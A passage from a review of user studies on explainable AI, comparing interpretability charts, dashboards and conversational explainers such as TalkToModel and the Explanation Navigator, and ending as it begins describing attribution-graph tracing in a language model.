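Kaur and colleagues thought the charts encouraged quick judgements, and a later experiment with 119 participants supports this. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) found that practitioners with access to interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers explain the result through bounded rationality, the idea that people short of time and attention settle for an answer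 that seems good enough. A chart can supply such an answer before anyone examines the data.

### Visible weights and missed mistakes

In the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a chart of the model's inner workings added about one correct answer in twelve. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied whether seeing inside a model also helps people use its advice. In its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, the simplest kind of additive model. The displays were static. Some people saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight, but the two versions almost always made the same predictions.

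People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what the model would predict, and those who saw the weights of the eight-input model were worst. For ordinary apartments, people who used the two-input model with visible weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input black box. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were.

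The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added the full $350,000 for each bathroom. A person who could see that weight might be expected to spot the mistake.

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of visible weights on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
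| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates first | No clear effect |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No message about the odd layout | Smaller corrections |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd layout | No clear effect |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, because a message about the layout removed the disadvantage. But that experiment used only the two-input model, and two weights are not much information. Seeing how the price added up may instead have made the price look justified, an effect the message could also have removed.

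People can sometimes use an additive model's curves to improve on its predictions. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) found that participants who read the curves of a deliberately weakened bike-rental model made smaller errors than the model did. However, the researchers had told participants that the model was inaccurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's weights until the user asks for them, which would make the display interactive, but they did not test this. When they designed the misleading apartments, they used the weights to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. They were looking for a case the model would get wrong, whereas their participants were trying to estimate a price.

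## Filtering and combining several explanations

Hiding information until the user asks for it would work for other explanations as well as for a model's weights. An interface can let people choose how much of an explanation to see by sorting it, filtering it or opening up the details. It can also put several kinds of explanation on one screen, called a dashboard, and let people choose which to consult.

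### Choosing how much to see

*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) tested the first idea on 80 people in a university laboratory. The participants, who knew little about AI or insurance, had to advise a fictional customer about the price a model had quoted for her car insurance. Everyone saw a card for each input, showing how much that input had raised or lowered the price compared with the average.

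The researchers then added two things to the cards, separately and together, which made four versions:

- Context was extra text. It explained how the model sets a price, gave an insurance expert's note on how each input can affect it, and pointed out that the model ignores gender.
- Exploration meant buttons for re-sorting the cards, for example to put the inputs Marianne could change first. Behind each card was a page of prices for other values, which amounts to an ICE curve. In one screenshot, a premium of €187.22 would fall to €143.91 for a Citroën Saxo and rise to €236.81 for a Mercedes.

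With the screen still open, participants judged 22 statements about the explanations as true or false, or answered "I don't know". Then they rated their satisfaction.

| Version | Correct answers (of 22) | Satisfaction (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Cards with exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Cards with context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Cards with both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Someone who guessed true or false every time would get about 11 right. Both additions made people significantly more satisfied, but exploration did not improve their scores. Context raised scores by slightly more than one correct answer, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

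With about 40 people on each side of the comparison, exploration could have added at most about 0.75 correct answers out of 22. In the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, editing inputs added about two correct answers out of 12. Bove and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because people expect insurers to be secretive and are pleased by any openness. That might explain the satisfaction ratings, but not the scores.

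The questions are a more likely reason. The sample statements concern whether an input affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether it would affect another person's price in the same way. The cards already showed the first two. The prices for other cars would have helped someone predict a new quote, but none of the sample statements require that. The admissions quiz, by contrast, covered other profiles and the effects of changes. The context was closer to what this test measured. For instance, participants could read there that gender didn't affect the price.

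Panigrahi and colleagues studied how people react to similar controls on explanations of images. They showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier's decisions. Some were heatmaps of the important areas, some were bar charts of features such as wings, and some matched parts of the photograph to parts of training pictures. Each kind came in a static version and three interactive ones:

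- a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation
- labels or markers that appeared when the user pointed at part of the explanation
- menus that edited the bird, for example by turning a red wing blue, and updated the explanation and the prediction.

Twelve people said the slider made the explanations less overwhelming, and 18 liked the labels. But 12 people found the edits overwhelming. Users could create 64 versions of a bird from six menus with two options each, and several parts of the explanation could change at once. In 61 of the 72 trials with edits, participants changed one feature and put it back before trying the next.

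Even so, 20 of the 24 thought the edits were useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. Six used them to work out something that had confused them in the static charts, such as why some features were crossed out. People's ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly across the four versions.

Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that designers consider allowing only one edit at a time. This would make each effect easier to see, but it would hide any rule that depends on two features together, like the second bank's requirement for both income and savings. Users would never see 57 of the 64 birds, because those differ from the original in at least two features.

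The study is better evidence of how comfortable participants were than of how much they learned. The explanations were mock-ups, participants had only about two minutes with each, and the results are ratings and comments rather than performance scores. The researchers also warn that people might keep editing an image until the explanation fits what they already believe.

### One applicant, three explanations

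Sliders and sorting buttons rearrange a single kind of explanation, and many user studies offer only one kind. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counts 58 studies that used feature importance, 36 of which used no other kind of explanation. Counterfactuals appeared in only eight, usually alongside another kind.

The case of the first bank's applicant, who scored 28 points and needed 35, shows what a second and third kind of explanation can add. Suppose the applicant wants to know which input hurt the application most, and a dashboard displays three explanations of the refusal.

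| Explanation | What it shows | Input that seems to matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Income −6, debt −4, years in the job −2 | Income |
| Counterfactual | Approved if the debt were 3,000 euros | Debt |
| ICE curves | +1 point per thousand euros of income, −1 per thousand of debt, +2 per year in the job | Years in the job |

All three explanations are correct, yet each seems to point to a different input. Only feature importance answers the question. The counterfactual gives just one of the changes that would be enough to change the outcome, and the curves show the effect of changing an input, not how much its current value hurt the application.

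How steep a curve looks also depends on how the designer draws it. If two charts are equally wide, but one covers incomes up to 100,000 euros and the other covers up to 20 years in a job, the income curve climbs 100 points and the job curve only 40, so the applicant would think the income curve was steeper.

Other questions need the other two explanations. Feature importance could mislead applicants who used it to decide what to change. They might assume that an input with a negative contribution is too low and should be raised, which for debt would mean borrowing more. That mistake is very unlikely with debt, but it is easier to make with an input such as the number of past loans, where people may not know whether a higher number helps or hurts their application.

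Users can therefore answer more questions with a dashboard than with any one explanation, provided they match each question to the right chart. People who work with models can sometimes do this. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched practitioners look for bugs in image-recognition models. Two-thirds succeeded, combining visual and written explanations in no standard order. The researchers still concluded that such interfaces should guide their users more.

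People outside the field may need that guidance even for a simple question. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) gave five people with healthcare backgrounds a dashboard for a model that predicts heart disease, as a baseline for a chat system. When asked which feature had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed both rankings in adjacent panels, and two of the five said they weren't sure which one the question meant. Five people are too few to estimate how common this mistake is.

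### Clear charts and wrong conclusions

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, investigated whether people notice when an explanation can't answer a question. They recruited 200 people online, most of whom knew almost nothing about machine learning. The scenario was a home health service whose model predicts a person's risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

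- feature importance across all cases, as a bar chart
- a decision surface, which is a map of the predictions for one person as two inputs vary and the others stay fixed
- a counterfactual, as a sentence
- the model itself, which was either a decision tree or an equation with its weights.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed how much the model relied on body mass index (BMI) and insulin, but not whether higher values would raise or lower the predicted risk.

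| Explanation | Correct when the explanation settled the question | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The approximate figures follow from the paper's regression results.)

Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are most likely to misread the explanations they understand best. The evidence is fairly thin. The study tested only four explanations, and on the statements that the explanation didn't settle, only the counterfactual clearly differed from the others. Each explanation was also paired with its own statement, and some statements were more tempting to accept than others. Most people would guess that a higher BMI raises the risk of diabetes, so a participant who answered "true" may have relied on common knowledge rather than the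 bar chart.

The pattern also doesn't hold across individual participants. Those who did better on the statements that the explanations settled were about as accurate as everyone else on the statements that the explanations left open. So understanding a chart made people neither more nor less likely to misread it.

More importantly, participants were bad at recognising the limits of all four explanations. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to half of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average. They seem to have chosen it a little over a quarter of the time when it was right and about a fifth of the time when it was wrong, so they could barely tell when it applied. With feature importance and with the model itself, participants who missed the limit were more confident than those who saw it.

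As a possible remedy, Xuan and colleagues proposed showing together explanations that fill each other's gaps. For example, if people tend to treat a counterfactual as a ranking of inputs, the designer could put an actual ranking next to it.

### Nine people, a dashboard and a chatbot

Three of the same researchers tried this in the interviews for *Explanation Navigator*. The nine participants had no training in machine learning, but all had applied for a credit card. They described their reasoning as they answered the questions about Alex's credit decision, using one explanation at a time.

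They read what was on the charts well. When they needed something the charts didn't show, they made assumptions:

| Explanation | Unsupported assumption | People who made it (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | An input's contribution shows which way to change it | 4 |
| Counterfactual | The inputs that change are the most important ones | 7 |
| ICE curves | The slope or shape of a curve shows how important the input is | 9 |
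| ICE curves | The curve's position at the current value shows whether that value helped or hurt | 6 |
| ICE curves | The trends also hold for other applicants | 9 |

One person concluded from three negative contributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Someone reasoning this way would advise the bank's applicant to borrow more.

The researchers call these explanations "leaky", by analogy with leaky abstractions in software. Software usually lets a programmer save a file without knowing how the disk works, but the abstraction leaks when something goes wrong and the programmer needs those details. An explanation also hides how it was made. Someone can see from an ICE curve that a higher income would raise the score without knowing how the program drew the curve. But to understand that the slope doesn't measure importance, they have to know that the program varied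 one input, held the others fixed and never compared the current value with anything. If they don't know this, they guess at how the curve was made.

So whether an explanation, such as this curve, is leaky depends on the question. Unlike the illusion of explanatory depth, the idea of leaky explanations attributes part of the problem to what the explanation hides. The remedy it suggests is to tell people the hidden detail when they need it.

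The researchers first tried two simpler remedies. They put all three explanations on a dashboard, which contained the answers to all the questions, and asked participants to go through the questions again. Participants tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive and use the others as confirmation. One participant had ranked the inputs by their ICE curves, saw that the feature importance chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that ICE curves can rank inputs. Another couldn't make sense of the feature importance chart and kept using the curves for everything.

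Next, participants chose one explanation and asked a chatbot about it. Like an ordinary conversational explainer, the chatbot used a language model to work out what the person wanted to know and pick a suitable explanation. This made it easier to find the right information, but participants often kept their earlier misreadings. One read about feature importance and still believed that the inputs in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another wondered why curves couldn't rank inputs and said, "I would rather use ICE to find the information". The chatbot had shown them a better source without explaining what was wrong with the first one.

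These interviews give convincing evidence of how the mistakes happen, but less evidence of how often the remedies fail, because the researchers give examples of people who kept their misreadings without counting how many changed their minds. Everyone also saw the dashboard after committing to answers based on single explanations. People who see all three charts from the start might form fewer wrong ideas, although the healthcare dashboard gives little reason to expect this.

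### Telling people what a chart can't show

The researchers then built a chatbot that corrects the misreading first. They took the idea from research on refutation texts, which teach by naming a misconception, explaining why it is wrong and giving the right account. Their system, the Explanation Navigator, goes through four steps for each question:

1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide that, using a prepared description of each explanation's purpose, method and limits.
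3. If it can't, the system explains why.
4. It then shows an explanation that can.

Suppose the bank's applicant is looking at the ICE curves and asks which input hurt them most. The Navigator would reply that each curve shows the effect of changing one input while the others stay the same, so the curves can't rank the inputs. It would then show the feature importance chart, with income at −6. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, but ordinary programs calculate the numbers.

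The researchers tested it online with 316 people, using feature importance for half and ICE curves for the other half. They randomly split each half into three groups. The first group saw only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. The second could also ask a chatbot that went through only the first three steps, so it explained the chart's limits but offered nothing else. The third had the full Navigator. Everyone studied two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each.

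The researchers then took the chatbots away and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. Each question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of them.

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and suitable explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope questions, feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
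| Out-of-scope questions, ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| In-scope questions, feature importance | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

The first column is a useful check on the interviews, where people may invent an answer because the question seems to require one. Here "cannot tell" was always an option, and people who had only the explanation still usually failed to choose it when they should have.

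Stating the limits raised the share of correct answers to out-of-scope questions by about 20 percentage points. Adding a suitable explanation raised it by another 16 points for feature importance and 26 for ICE curves. The researchers suggest that the second explanation helps by contrast, since people can more easily see that a curve doesn't rank the inputs when it is next to a chart that does. People may also give up a wrong answer more easily once they have a right one.

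The Navigator made people better at telling in-scope questions from out-of-scope ones, rather than only teaching them to answer "cannot tell" more often. Participants in the earlier study by Xuan and colleagues could barely make this distinction. To raise their out-of-scope score from 28.7% to 65.7% by switching answers at random, people would have had to change about half of their other answers to "cannot tell". Their in-scope score for feature importance would then have dropped from 67.6% to about 33%. Instead it rose to 80.4%, and the in-scope score for ICE curves rose by 13.4 points.

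They may still have learned something fairly narrow. Participants answered the same five kinds of question about both new applicants, and the page that introduced the chatbots suggested practice questions similar to several of them. A participant could have remembered that feature importance doesn't show what happens when a value rises, and applied this rule in the test. The rule is true and worth knowing, but the test doesn't show whether participants who did this would notice a limit that nobody had pointed out.

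### Was it the chatbot?

The group that got only the explanation is a weak comparison for the other two. Its members finished the study in 10.1 minutes on average, while the others took about 16, including six or seven minutes with the chatbot. The chatbot groups also read in their introduction that their goal was to find out what the chart could and couldn't show. The first group didn't see that page, though its members did learn that the quiz would be about whether the chart gave enough information. Some of the 20-point gain attributed to stating the limits could therefore come from extra time and a clearer instruction.

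The comparison between the two chatbot groups is much fairer. People in both groups had the same introduction, asked roughly 12 questions each and took almost the same time. The only difference was whether the chatbot followed its correction with a suitable explanation. Both groups were equally free to explore, so the further gains of 16 and 26 points came from the reply people got when they asked something the chart couldn't answer.

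The experiment had no group with an ordinary chatbot, which would have offered the suitable explanation without stating the limits. The researchers left the chatbot out because it had failed in the interviews. But the nine people interviewed had already settled on their answers, while the online participants were seeing the charts for the first time. Without a chatbot group, it isn't clear how much of the Navigator's success depends on telling people what they got wrong.

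People who used the Navigator still missed more than a third of the out-of-scope questions. The system also made errors of its own, choosing the right tool for only 83 of 100 questions that the researchers checked by hand.

People's opinions followed a different pattern from their scores. With feature importance, those who learned only about the limits rated the chart as less detailed than people who had no chatbot, even though they read it more accurately. The rating recovered with the full Navigator. In the insurance experiment, the sorting buttons and extra prices made people more satisfied without improving their scores. A designer who relied on users' preferences might therefore keep the buttons and drop the information about limits.

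The researchers decided against listing all of a chart's limits at the start, because the list would be long and readers would have to work out which parts mattered to them. But a sheet covering only the five kinds of question in the test would be short, and it could correct the same misreadings as the Navigator, with a suitable chart beside each correction. Comparing the two would show whether people need to ask the questions themselves or learn as much from reading the corrections.

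## Asking the questions in conversation

People type their questions to the Explanation Navigator in ordinary language, much as they did with Glass-Box. Glass-Box could handle only a few kinds of question about one decision tree, but other systems now take a much wider range of questions about almost any model that makes predictions from a table of data. Users of these systems need to know what they want to find out, but they don't need to know that ICE curves exist.

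### From a question to an answer

Suppose the first bank's refused applicant types, "Would I get the loan if I owed 3,000 euros?" A typical system answers in three steps:

1. It translates the question into commands, here to set the debt to 3,000 euros and make a prediction.
2. It runs the commands on the bank's model, which gives a score of 35 and approves the loan.
3. It puts the result into words, such as "With a debt of 3,000 euros, the model would approve the loan."

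*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers questions about a model in conversation, using two dozen operations. Some select a group of cases or change an input. Others rank the inputs, find counterfactuals or look for patterns in the model's mistakes. TalkToModel can also combine operations. To find how a drop of ten in glucose would affect the predicted diabetes risk of men over 20, it selects those men, lowers their glucose and runs the model again.

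A small language model translates the user's questions into commands. For each new data set, the program generates 20,000 to 40,000 example questions with matching commands and trains the language model on them. It then restricts the model's output to valid commands. Fixed templates turn the results into sentences, and two operations use earlier parts of the conversation so a user can ask about "them" or "that group".

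Newer systems do most of this work with a general language model that can call other programs as tools. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives such a model 11 functions, one for each common kind of question. The model selects a function if one is needed, fills in the details from the conversation, and prompts the user for any that are missing. Then it writes the reply in its own words. As in the Explanation Navigator, ordinary programs still do the calculations.

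### Where errors get in

Mistakes can happen at each step. TalkToModel's best translator produced exactly the right commands for 64% of test questions about credit, 66% about reoffending and 77% about diabetes. The translator got only 24% to 51% right when questions needed a combination of operations that was missing from the training examples. This measure is strict because different commands can sometimes give the same answer.

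A wrong command can be hard to notice because it still runs. Suppose the applicant follows up with "What if it were 2,000?", meaning the debt, and the system changes the income instead. The model would approve the loan with a debt of 2,000 euros, but the system would report a refusal, which is the correct result for an income of 2,000 euros. The user can catch the mistake only if the reply states which input the system changed.

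SimXAI chose the right function for 86% of single questions and for 92.5% and 96% of questions in two sets of longer conversations. Its language model words the replies freely, so they can also depart from what the function returned, a risk that templates avoid. This happened in 6% to 9% of test replies. If the two kinds of error are independent, about one reply in eight in the longer conversations would contain at least one.

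The language model in SimXAI has 8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, and a stronger one should make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But it would still report a misleading explanation if LIME approximated the bank's model badly. To limit this problem, TalkToModel calculates several rankings of the inputs with LIME and SHAP, adds random noise to the top inputs in each, and keeps the ranking for which the noise changes the prediction most.

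None of this helps people who don't know what to ask. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a chat system for planning software. A parent who can't fit everything into an afternoon might ask how to find time to cook dinner and learn that it would mean cancelling a sports match. In a pilot study, people without technical training often struggled to think of questions. They asked only a narrow range and used the explanations less than the researchers intended, so the researchers added a language model that suggests questions.

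### Looking up answers

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard that offers similar analyses. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Everyone used each tool to answer five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, and could say they couldn't find the answer.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
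|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

Healthcare workers got about 79% of the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions in the total. They were also faster with TalkToModel, and the median time per question for all participants was 76 seconds, compared with 159 seconds with the dashboard.

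Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important inputs for one patient. People using TalkToModel could ask these questions directly, but people using the dashboard had to open the right tab, switch from the whole data set to a single patient, choose the patient and sort the inputs. The five people who read the wrong ranking on the heart-disease dashboard had the same trouble.

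These are good results for a reference tool, but participants had the tool open while they answered, so they could copy its replies without learning how the model works. Participants with machine-learning training got every answer right with TalkToModel, but only 54% of them said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard. One wrote, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself".

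The SimXAI study used the same kind of test. It replaced the conversational part of TalkToModel but kept the diabetes model and the explanations. Thirty people without technical training used both versions. They answered 92.1% of the questions correctly with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original, and needed half as many messages per correct answer with SimXAI.

Changing only how the system interpreted questions and worded its replies raised the score by 33 percentage points. But the original TalkToModel did much worse here than in the earlier study, probably because the questions were different. Some were designed to require follow-up questions, which TalkToModel handles worst. Like the earlier test, this one measured how well people could get answers from the system, although Nguyen and colleagues present the improvement as better understanding of the model.

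### Talking to a hidden expert

To find out whether people learn anything lasting from a conversation, researchers have to test them after it ends. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) did this with 120 university students and staff. Each participant saw explanations of an image classifier's decisions. Half saw the patches of the picture that LIME picked out, and the others saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which colours the areas that most influenced the decision.

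Participants then either reread the page for 15 minutes or discussed it in a chat window with what they believed was an AI system. The replies came from a human expert, so the experiment shows the effect of conversation when the answers are good. Before and after this step, participants looked at five pictures that three classifiers had all labelled the same way, and used the explanations to judge which classifier would be most accurate on new pictures.

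| | Correct choices, before → after | Self-reported understanding (1–7), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 |
| LIME, rereading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 |
| Grad-CAM, rereading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 |

The conversation raised scores by between half and three-quarters of a question out of five. Rereading for the same amount of time had almost no effect, so extra time doesn't explain the improvement. But the people in conversation also received new information. The researchers had chosen pictures for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations, such as one that highlighted a cat's head and body and ignored the background. An expert or a better page could have taught people to look for this in a few sentences.

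The 397 questions participants asked show what the page had left out. Only 16 were about how to read the picture, while 180 were about basic concepts, such as what a deep learning model or an explanation method is. Another 91 were about how the explanation methods work, 68 about what the classifiers can do and how accurate they are, and 42 about other possible explanations.

Participants asked few questions about the pictures, even though some had misread them. Several thought a heatmap showed real heat, and one asked how the system could measure it, "since the animal isn't generating heat". Others thought LIME was the classifier. The experts had not expected such questions and admitted that they often couldn't predict what people would ask.

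In a sequel, *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the expert with EMCEE, a language model they had trained for the job. They divided 60 people among EMCEE, the same model without the extra training, and rereading. Averaged over four explanation methods, correct choices rose by 21 percentage points with EMCEE, 8 with the model without the extra training, and 2 with rereading. Each combination of group and method had only five people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

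Three annotators also checked a sample of the replies and judged 80% to 87% of EMCEE's factually correct, depending on the type of question, and 70% to 77% of the untrained model's. People who talked to the untrained model still rated their understanding 0.8 points higher afterwards on the 7-point scale, although their scores rose by less than half a question out of five.

### Choosing from prepared questions

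*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared conversation with a much stronger alternative. The model in the study predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group could click on prepared questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed, and the answers appeared in a chat window. The other group got a report that answered all the questions in the same order, so they had at least as much information as the group that asked.

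Participants first predicted the model's decisions from intuition alone. Then they used the explanations to study a series of people, and after each one they predicted the decision for a slightly altered version of that person. Finally, they repeated the first test without explanations.

The people who had asked questions did better on the final test than the readers (p = 0.004). Based on the published statistics, a randomly chosen person who asked questions had about a 65% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen reader. The people who asked questions did not rate their understanding any higher, and the groups did not differ significantly during the learning stage.

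This is some of the best evidence that choosing what to look at can help people learn, even when it gives them no extra information. It may have helped by breaking a long report into short answers. If so, a report that revealed one answer at a time might work as well.

The analysis also left out 93 of the 200 people recruited. Most of the reasons were ordinary, such as failing attention checks or not finishing. But the researchers also excluded anyone who justified a final answer with "Work Life Balance", a decoy attribute that had no effect on the predictions. This mistake could reflect inattention, but it could also reflect a misunderstanding of the model, which the experiment was supposed to measure.

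Among participants who asked questions, Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more questions, especially about what would happen if a single attribute changed. They typically began by asking which attributes were most important, while the others more often began with single changes. Yet both groups rated the answers about single changes least useful. More motivated people may have both asked more and learned more, so we can't conclude that asking in this order would help everyone.

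### Better conversation, more overreliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) studied whether conversation improves decisions. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications. They first decided on each application alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their decision. The AI was right 70% of the time.

One group got the advice without explanations. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP charts, counterfactuals and what-if queries. The other three groups got the same explanations through a chat window. One clicked on prepared questions, another clicked on questions that steered them back to their own reasons, and the last typed to an agent built on GPT-4.

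| | Advice only | Dashboard | Chat | Chat about own reasons | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

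Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. It averaged 64.5%, which is lower than if people had accepted all of the AI's advice. Explanations made people more likely to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. Most of the overreliance was already present with the dashboard. The agent increased it, and people who used the agent gave up a correct answer significantly more often than those with the dashboard.

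He and colleagues suggest that fluent replies strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth. That is plausible, but unlike Chromik and colleagues, they did not test for the illusion directly. They also added the agent in a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan.

People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two chats with prepared questions. On the objective measure, people who used the agent did significantly worse than everyone else who had explanations. These results don't support the abstract's claim that conversation led to a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did.

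That measure is an unusual one. Participants named the three features that had most influenced their own decision, and the researchers compared these with SHAP's ranking of all 11 features for the model. The top feature was worth 11 points, the next 10, and so on down to 1. In the usual form of this score, later choices count for less:

score = (r₁ + r₂/log₂3 + r₃/log₂4) / 21.8

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the points for the three features, and 21.8 is the highest possible total. Someone who named the model's top three in order would score 1. Naming the fourth, fifth and sixth would score 0.71, and picking three at random would score about 0.59 on average.

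A high score means that a person's reasons matched the model's, not that the person knew the model's reasons. Suppose a participant learns that the model relies mainly on credit history, thinks this is unfair to a young applicant, and decides based on income instead. They understand the model but lose points for disagreeing with it. Someone who copies the top three features from a SHAP chart gets full marks, even if they couldn't predict how a higher income would affect the model's decision. The agent's users may have understood less, or they may have spent their time on explanations other than the SHAP chart.

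### A chatbot against written answers

The Explanation Navigator was deliberately built without a written list of each chart's limits. Kruschel and colleagues tried something similar to such a list in their bike-rental experiment. All 42 participants saw the curves of the weakened additive model. Half could ask a chatbot about them, and the other half had a page of written questions and answers, based on questions people had asked in a pretest and on the topics the chatbot was meant to cover.

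Participants practised on 16 cases and learned the true number of rentals after each one. The researchers then took away the chatbot and the written answers and tested everyone on new cases. They also asked eight questions about how the model behaved and eight about where it went wrong.

| | Chatbot | Written answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (bike rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model |
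| Questions about the model | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about its mistakes | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

Both groups beat the model, with an average error of 99.3 rentals across the two, and none of the differences between the groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change the results much, because the differences were so small. But their data are consistent with larger effects on the questions about the model, from the chatbot lowering scores by about 9 percentage points to raising them by about 15, slightly more than one question in eight.

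It is also unclear whether either kind of help mattered, because every group had help. Participants made only modest use of it, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. They may have beaten the model because the practice cases showed them where it went wrong, or because they already knew that few people cycle in a strong wind. Kruschel and colleagues add that the curves may have been clear enough without help. They plan to include a black-box model and a group without help in their full study.

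### What conversation has to beat

These experiments seem to disagree about whether conversation helps, but they compared it with different alternatives.

| Alternative to conversation | What it left people to do | Did conversation do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the same page (Zhang and colleagues) | Answer their own questions | Yes |
| A full report (Mindlin and colleagues) | Pick out what mattered | Yes |
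| A dashboard, for looking up facts (Slack and colleagues) | Find the right chart and settings | Yes |
| A dashboard, for judging loans (He and colleagues) | Decide when to trust the advice | No |
| Written answers to common questions (Kruschel and colleagues) | Find the right entry | No |

Conversation did better when it saved people work. A chatbot can find the right chart, which is most of the work in looking up a fact. It can't do as much for someone judging a loan, because none of the five explanations showed whether the advice was right. A chatbot adds less when someone has already written clear answers to the common questions. But the experiments also differed in their models, tests and participants, so this explanation of the results needs a direct test, with one group for each alternative and the same questions for everyone.

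Conversation should have its clearest advantage over a page with misunderstandings nobody has foreseen, such as the belief that a heatmap shows temperature. A page would not have corrected that belief before the experts heard about it, but afterwards one added sentence could correct it for most later readers, including those who would never have thought to ask.

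## Exploring the inside of a neural network

A person reading a bank model's curves already knows what income and debt are, but the activity inside a large neural network doesn't come with such familiar labels. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through many layers of computation. Users have to work out what the parts of this activity represent before they can ask how one part affects another. Their guesses become part of the explanation, and nobody has a set of correct answers to check them against.

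Interfaces for this kind of exploration began with image classifiers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an interactive article from 2018, let readers point to part of a photograph and see generated pictures of what the network detected there, along with the labels each detection supported. Activation atlases, introduced in 2019, arranged such pictures on a map with similar ones close together, so people could browse a whole layer at once. Newer interfaces for language models also show how the things a network detects affect one another.

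### Tracing one answer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such an interface in 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the interface produces an "attribution graph", a diagram of the steps that lead to one output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the interface to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

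When given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then finding the capital of Texas, or by having memorised that "Austin" follows this kind of sentence about Dallas.

The obvious place to look is the network's individual neurons, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the first one's neurons with 30 million units of its own, called features. Training minimised a quantity of this form:

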